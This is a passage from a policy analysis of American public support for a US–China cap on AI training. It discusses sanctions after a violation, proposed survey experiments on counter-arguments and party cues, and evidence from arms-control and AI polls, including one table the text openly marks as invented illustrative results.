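| Effect on the agreement | Many other members remain | A two-country cap has one member left |

The scores used earlier for the AI race show how much harder it is to rely on sanctions alone. When China breaks the cap, the United States gets 0 by keeping it and 2 by racing. Suppose it keeps the cap and imposes sanctions, which cost it k in lost trade and have a chance s of making China comply again. If they work, the United States is back at 4, so on average it gets

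4s − k

Sanctions beat racing only when s is greater than (2 + k)/4. Even if imposing them doesn't lower the payoff, they need a better than 50% chance of success, and if it lowers the payoff by 1 point, they need a better than 75% chance. The calculation also favors sanctions by assuming that China gives up its lead when it returns to the cap. If the lead is permanent, sanctions that take two years to work may come too late.

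This casts doubt on the finding that few people want to abandon their own country's restraint. Beiser-McGrath and Bernauer themselves say that concerns about reciprocity matter in trade and security, and earlier polls showed that support for building AI weapons rises by about 15 points when people hear that others are building them. People who don't want their country to match China's coal use could easily still want it to train larger models because China does.

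There is another reason to expect a different result with AI. When other countries burned slightly more fossil fuel, 7% of the Americans in the 2013 study wanted their own country to do less about emissions, but 9% wanted it to do more, and some explained that somebody had to make up for the damage. These reactions cancelled out. With an AI cap, the first group would still have a reason to want their country's limits relaxed, but tightening them would not obviously make up for another country's violation. Average support for the cap could therefore fall even if people were no more vindictive about AI than about fossil fuels.

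This test could only partly overturn the finding that news of others' failures leaves support for agreements intact. Americans who read about China's coal use wanted China included in the agreement, and news that rivals were building AI weapons didn't noticeably reduce support for global limits on such weapons. After a violation, people may want to suspend their own country's cap and still want a new agreement with better inspections.

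Support for sanctions seems more likely to carry over from climate policy to AI, since people have more reason to punish a violation that endangers them. But that support would no longer show that they want to keep the cap, because many might want both sanctions and retaliation in kind. In climate policy, sanctions were a popular alternative to such retaliation.

Some people would keep the cap even if China cheated, because they fear an accident in an American laboratory. They would still benefit from a domestic limit, just as people with asthma benefit when a coal plant closes. The climate results probably apply better to them than to people who accepted the cap as a bargain with China.

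### Asking Americans about a broken AI cap

The AI experiments described earlier don't show whether people would support staying in an agreement after a violation. Researchers could test this by telling 3,000 Americans that the United States and China adopted a training cap a year ago. A random third would read that both countries have complied. The others would read that inspectors have caught China training a banned model. Some of them would read that experts say the model has put China one month ahead, and the rest that it has put China two years ahead.

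Respondents should have to choose only one of the four responses in the table at the start. If they could tick several, they could support sanctions without saying what should happen to the American cap. The survey should also state what sanctions would cost an average household. With 1,000 people per version, the margin of error on the difference between two versions would be about 4 percentage points. If most people kept the cap when China was a month ahead but not when it was two years ahead, the climate findings would be a good guide only to how people respond to minor violations.

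A separate experiment should vary the strength of the evidence against China. The climate scenario left no doubt that the country had broken its word. After a real AI violation, Americans might hear an accusation from their own intelligence agencies and a denial from Beijing, and some would hesitate to punish China or leave the agreement on disputed evidence.

A ban on chip exports should also be a separate option from general trade sanctions. Ending imports of Chinese furniture would cost China money but not reduce its AI lead, while withholding chips could make the next banned model harder to train. People who fear falling behind might therefore agree to keep the American cap a little longer if chip exports were banned. The threat is weaker if the United States already withholds its best chips, because it would have little more to withhold after a violation.

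## Testing whether support survives counter-arguments and party cues

A treaty limiting AI may do well in a poll because nobody has argued against it yet. If a president sent one to the Senate, opponents would say that China will cheat, that inspectors will steal American secrets and that the United States will fall behind. Some people who had supported the treaty in a poll would then change their minds.

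It is hard to predict how many supporters would change their minds after hearing counter-arguments or party cues, because most people know little about arms control. In a 2023 survey of 5,002 people in five Western countries, respondents reported rather limited knowledge of the subject, according to Peace Research Center Prague's *New Report* (2024). The political scientists Michal Smetana, Marek Vranka and Ondřej Rosendorf argue that people therefore judge treaties by simple rules of thumb, which politicians and experts can exploit, according to the center's *New article on public support for arms control*. Researchers call the stated position of a politician or expert an elite cue, and the position of a party or its leader a party cue.

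### Choosing the arguments, their order and their source

The best opposing arguments to test are those that real opponents use, in wording they would accept. Each should be tested separately, because better inspections would address "China will cheat" but not "we will lose our lead even if China complies."

If people read arguments on both sides, the last one will be freshest in their minds, so researchers should randomize the order. An argument from a party leader contains both a reason and an endorsement, and researchers can separate their effects only by showing some people the same argument without the leader's name.

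Finally, researchers have to decide whether to survey the same people again later. A person may turn against a treaty right after reading that China will cheat, but forget the argument within two weeks. Pollsters in 1982 skipped most of these steps when they asked supporters of a nuclear freeze whether they would still want it if cheating could not be detected.

Here are invented results from a fuller test, with 1,000 people per version:

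| What people read | Support at once | Support two weeks later |
|---|---|---|
| The treaty only | 70% | 69% |
| The treaty, and an argument that China will cheat | 50% | 62% |
| The same argument from their own party's leader | 42% | 55% |
| The argument, and a reply that inspectors would catch most violations | 64% | 66% |

The argument lowers support for the treaty by 20 points at first but by only 7 after two weeks. Adding the leader's name lowers support by another 8 points at first and 7 later, so in this example the effect of the endorsement fades less than the effect of the argument. The reply restores 14 of the 20 points.

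The margin of error on a difference between two versions is about 4 points in the first survey. It rises to about 5 if only 700 people per version answer again, so the later 7-point loss is only just detectable. Researchers should also check that similar kinds of people dropped out of each version, since those who felt strongly about the argument may be more likely to return.

### A weapons treaty argued from both sides

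The Program for Public Consultation at the University of Maryland shows everyone both sides. Kull, Fehsenfeld and Lewitus (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence*, describe the procedure:

1. Respondents read a briefing on the proposal.
2. They judge how convincing they find strong arguments for and against it.
3. They make a final recommendation. They also rate how acceptable the proposal is, from 0 to 10.

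Experts on each side of the debate review the text beforehand, and the researchers revise it in response.

One proposal was for the United States to work with other nations on a treaty banning lethal autonomous weapons. In the 2024 version, a UN agency would enforce the ban, and member countries would have to disclose how their weapons use AI and let the agency inspect them. Countries outside the treaty would come under pressure to ban the weapons too.

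The programme repeated the exercise with 1,202 adults in the summer of 2025. Between 60% and 64% found the opposing arguments convincing, such as the claim that restraint by the United States and its allies could give enemies the upper hand. Between 74% and 81% found the supporting arguments convincing, such as the claim that the risk of losing control of such weapons is too high. In the end, 74% favoured the treaty, according to the Program for Public Consultation's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

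If 64% accepted the most successful opposing argument and 74% favoured the treaty, at least 38% (64 + 74 − 100) did both. So an objection that most poll respondents find convincing won't necessarily defeat a treaty.

The 74% figure is better evidence of considered support than a quick poll question would give. But it doesn't show whether the arguments raised or lowered support, because everyone read them and there was no comparison group.

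The argument about enemies also differs somewhat from the argument that a rival will cheat, because it concerns enemies who decide to use autonomous weapons, and a respondent could easily picture a country that never signed the ban. An opponent in a real campaign would add that compliance with such a ban is very hard to verify.

Enforcement was part of the proposal, so its separate effect on support is unknown. The researchers could measure it by removing the agency from half the questionnaires and leaving everything else the same. They could also vary whether China and Russia join, which the 2024 text left open. The question was whether to work towards a treaty, which is easier to agree to than joining one whose terms and members are known.

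The 2024 survey included a second treaty that is closer to the cap on AI training. Member countries would agree on rules for large-scale AI, such as requiring that human operators can always shut it down, and an international agency would inspect their projects and help to fix problems. Kull and colleagues report that 77% favoured it, including 71% of Republicans and 84% of Democrats. The text mentioned no penalties for members, and the survey had no version with penalties, so the result doesn't show whether adding them would change support. Majorities also accepted the argument that international agencies may abuse their power (Program for Public Consultation, 2024).

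### Did support for the weapons ban fall?

Support for the autonomous weapons treaty was 81% in 2024, 7 points higher than in 2025, but the samples were different. The 2024 sample was 3,610 registered voters from one provider, while the 2025 sample was adults, registered or not, from several online panels. This appears to matter, because the share who had read or heard "a lot" or "some" about concerns over AI fell from 73% in 2024 to 65% in the figures published by the Program for Public Consultation (2025). AI was hardly getting less news coverage, so the second sample probably contained more people who don't follow the subject.

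The other proposals that appeared in both surveys provide a rough check.

| Proposal | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Government tests before AI makes important decisions | 81% | 79% |
| Government audits of such AI | 77% | 78% |
| Disclosure of training data | 72% | 74% |
| Ban on deepfakes in campaign adverts | 84% | 80% |
| Labels on deepfakes | 83% | 80% |
| Treaty banning autonomous weapons | 81% | 74% |

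If the new sample were simply less keen on regulation, support for all six should have fallen by similar amounts. Support for the treaty fell most, so it may have fallen partly for other reasons. It went from 85% to 77% among Democrats but only from 77% to 75% among Republicans, so Republicans turning against the treaty can't account for much of the fall, even though the Trump administration opposed regulating AI by then.

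### What a single opposing message can do

All respondents in the Maryland surveys read arguments on both sides. In an experiment on nuclear weapons, some people read a single objection to a treaty and others read none, so the results show how much each objection reduced support.

The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons bans possessing the weapons. UN members adopted it in 2017 without any nuclear-armed state, and the US government campaigned against it. *Antinormative Messaging, Group Cues, and the Nuclear Ban Treaty* (Herzog, Baron and Gibbons, 2022) tested messages opposing the treaty on 1,219 Americans, who were randomly assigned to five groups. One group read no criticism, three each read a different government argument, and the fifth read a group cue, a statement that people like them opposed the treaty.

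Daarstad, Park and Balogh (2023) reran the analysis in *A Comment on Herzog, Baron, and Gibbons (2022)* and reported the effects in percentage points. The intervals below are calculated from their standard errors.

| Message | Effect on support for joining | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Government: verification and enforcement are weak | −19.1 | −28 to −10 |
| Government: the US needs its weapons against other nuclear powers | −17.0 | −26 to −8 |
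| Group cue: people like you oppose it | −10.4 | −19 to −2 |
| Government: it undermines the older Non-Proliferation Treaty | −8.4 | −17 to 0 |

Without any criticism, 72% of women and 58% of men supported joining, or about 65% overall. The one-paragraph message about weak verification and enforcement would lower overall support to about 46%.

That message is the most relevant of the four to AI limits, because it told people that two of the conditions in this report were missing. But it also told them that their government opposed the treaty, which could have lowered support whatever the reason. The message about the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which also came from the government and lowered support by 8.4 points, gives a rough estimate of that effect. If that drop came entirely from the government's disapproval, then weak verification and enforcement account for the other 10.7 points of the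 larger drop caused by the first message. The margin of error is about 9 points, so the true figure could be anywhere from 2 to 20. The experiment can't separate the effect of weak verification from that of weak enforcement.

The messages had little effect on attitudes toward nuclear weapons themselves. People can evidently reject a treaty and still support its goal, so they might support a second treaty with better inspections.

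The criticism of verification and enforcement persuaded Democrats most, and the security argument persuaded Republicans most. Daarstad and colleagues found that the security argument lowered support by 28 points among women but only 7.5 among men. They also write that men became more supportive after reading about the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but the rise was 2.9 points with a standard error of 4.6, so it could easily be chance.

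The reanalysis found no serious errors, but it used the original answers, so it can't show whether other Americans would react the same way. In *Gender Analysis and the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons*, Herzog, Baron and Gibbons (2023) wonder whether the effects would be the same after Russia's invasion of Ukraine, since they collected the data in August 2019.

The same researchers ran a parallel experiment in Japan that month, and the messages there did not measurably reduce support. Baron, Gibbons and Herzog (2020), in *Japanese Public Opinion, Political Persuasion, and the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons*, report that 75% of people who read no criticism wanted Japan to join the treaty. Support in the other groups was between 72% and 75%, even among people who read the invented claim that 74% of respondents like them did not support it. With about 270 people per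 group, the margin of error on a difference is about 7 points, so the researchers could have missed a small drop, but not one as large as the American drop.

Japanese opinion on nuclear weapons goes back to Hiroshima and Nagasaki. No comparable event has shaped opinion on AI treaties, which most people have never had to consider, so I expect them to be at least as easy to argue against as the nuclear ban was in the United States. The 19-point drop is still closer to a worst case than a forecast, because a treaty's supporters would respond to the criticism. However, a real campaign against a treaty would repeat that criticism for months.

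### When the counter-argument is another policy

Opponents of a limit can offer voters an alternative instead of attacking it. A June 2026 survey by the AI Policy Institute, a think tank that favours regulating advanced AI, suggests how well this can work.

AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports answers from 1,007 likely voters to eight questions about federal oversight of AI. In five, people chose between oversight and a lighter approach, and in the other three, they supported or opposed a single proposal. Support for oversight ranged from 59% for national-security testing to 78% for mandatory standards over no regulation, and it always beat the alternative by at least five to two.

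A majority therefore held across all eight results, but its size varied over a 19-point range. That range doesn't measure the effect of wording alone, because the questions also covered different policies, such as national-security testing and mandatory standards. The institute used split samples for several topics, but its methodology section doesn't list which.

Two bans in the same survey are more revealing, because each faced two different alternatives.

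| Ban | Alternative | For the ban | For the alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI more powerful than today's | No regulation | 63% | 17% |
| | Mandatory safety standards | 21% | 66% |
| Local data centres | Data centres with no AI rules | 57% | 21% |
| | Data centres with AI guardrails | 38% | 47% |

The data-centre ban had the same wording in both questions, so the 19-point drop comes from the alternative, unless the same people answered both and the first question influenced the second. Support for a ban on more powerful AI, which the institute described as temporary, differed by 42 points.

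A poll could thus find that a large majority favors a US–China cap over no limits at all, even though the cap could still lose to a domestic safety law in a direct comparison. None of these questions mentioned a rival accepting the same rules. The closest one was about coordinating with allies on standards, which 55% supported and 26% opposed. Support was lower than for any of the eight oversight questions.

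The institute designed and ran the survey itself. It reports using balanced wording, but a sponsor that wants regulation can influence the results without writing an obviously loaded question.

- It chooses the opponent. The "no regulation" option put all responsibility for illegal activity on users, and only 8% chose it. When the alternative was voluntary review or company-led standards, 22% to 24% did.
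- It chooses which dangers to mention. The report lists bioweapons, cyberattacks, loss of human control and slower innovation. Three of these are reasons for rules and one is a reason against them. A sponsor that opposed regulation would probably have put losing to China on the list.
- It chooses the format. 86% agreed that the most powerful systems should have a guaranteed off switch, but some people tend to agree with any statement, and this one had no stated drawback.

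In 2023 the institute had the polling company YouGov repeat some of its earlier questions, and the results were similar. This makes it less likely that the earlier results depended on who was in the institute's online panels. But YouGov used the same wording, so the repeat couldn't test whether the wording affected the answers. A better test would be to have an opponent of regulation write half the versions of the questions and to assign the versions to respondents at random.

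### Two experiments too small to settle much

One researcher tested two exercises that might increase support for cooperation on advanced AI, in randomised experiments with 39 and 40 Americans. In the first, participants considered whom they would trust with sole control of a superintelligent AI, and most concluded that they would trust nobody. In the second, participants played a president deciding whether to attack China after an AI breakthrough. Neither exercise significantly changed attitudes to cooperation.

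With about 20 people in each group, the margin of error for the difference between two groups on a yes-or-no question is roughly 31 points, so even an effect as large as the 19 points in the nuclear experiment would probably have been missed. Detecting a 5-point effect four times out of five takes about 1,600 people per group.

These experiments used a seven-point scale, which is somewhat more sensitive. But average agreement that no single country should have sole control of superintelligent AI was already above 6, which left little room for an increase. If individual answers typically differ from the average by 1 point, the margin of error is about 0.6, so a message would have to persuade most of the remaining doubters to have a detectable effect.

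In the second experiment, 90% of conservatives authorised the attack, compared with 20% of liberals. The two groups' attitudes to cooperation did not differ significantly, but the sample of 40 was too small to rule out a large difference. A bigger study should also test opposing messages, since both exercises were meant to make cooperation more attractive.

### Do voters and party leaders line up on China?

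In the autumn of 2026, Trump and his voters put similar weight on staying ahead in AI. Goddard reported that in September's Politico poll, Trump's voters were especially likely to prioritise keeping a lead over China and other countries. Trump has said that the United States must have the world's most powerful AI systems. Swartz names him, Senator Ted Cruz and the former White House AI adviser David Sacks among those who argue that the United States could lose its lead by regulating AI. In Shenzhen in November, Trump again warned that regulation could hamper innovation, but he also said that he and Xi favoured minimal guardrails.

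The parties' voters had already divided on this by June, when 54% of Republicans and 34% of Democrats told Pew Research Center that it was important for the United States to lead in AI. Democratic voters' views matched their leaders' less closely than Republican voters' did. Joe Biden also stressed keeping AI out of the hands of adversaries like China, yet most Democrats didn't rate leadership as important. But Biden had been out of office for well over a year by then, so his statements are a poor guide to what Democrats were hearing in 2026.

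Republicans may care about the lead because Trump does. He may also be saying what his voters already thought, or he and they may both be drawing on older views about China and American power. One-time polls can't show which explanation is right, but Trump's remarks in November can't have caused answers that people gave in June or September.

The division also doesn't extend to every AI limit. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, 82% of Democrats and 77% of Republicans preferred mandatory standards to no regulation, and in the 2025 Maryland survey the parties were 2 points apart on the autonomous weapons treaty. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to support export controls (72% to 61%) and less likely to support coordinating standards with allies (49% to 55%). With about 340 Republicans in the sample, the gap on coordination could be due to chance.

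These similarities may not last if party leaders take clear and opposite positions on a particular treaty. Neither party starts with much of an advantage on the issue. In April, 51% of voters thought the Democrats would handle AI better and 46% the Republicans, a difference within the margin of error, according to Fox News (2026).

Because Trump has made mixed statements about AI regulation, researchers can test a party cue without deceiving anyone. A random third of respondents would read that he favoured minimal guardrails with China, another third would read that he warned regulation could hamper innovation, and the rest would read nothing about him. All would then judge the same US–China cap with inspections. Researchers should report results separately by party, because Democrats might move in the opposite direction from Republicans and hide the effect in the average. With 2,000 Republicans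 in the sample, the margin of error on the difference between two versions among Republicans would be about 5 points.

Neither statement is a position on the cap, so the experiment would probably understate how much an explicit endorsement could change support. Researchers could ask people to imagine that Trump had signed the treaty, or that a Democratic president had. Some Republicans would take Trump's signature as a sign that the terms were tough on China, so researchers should also ask how likely people think China is to comply.
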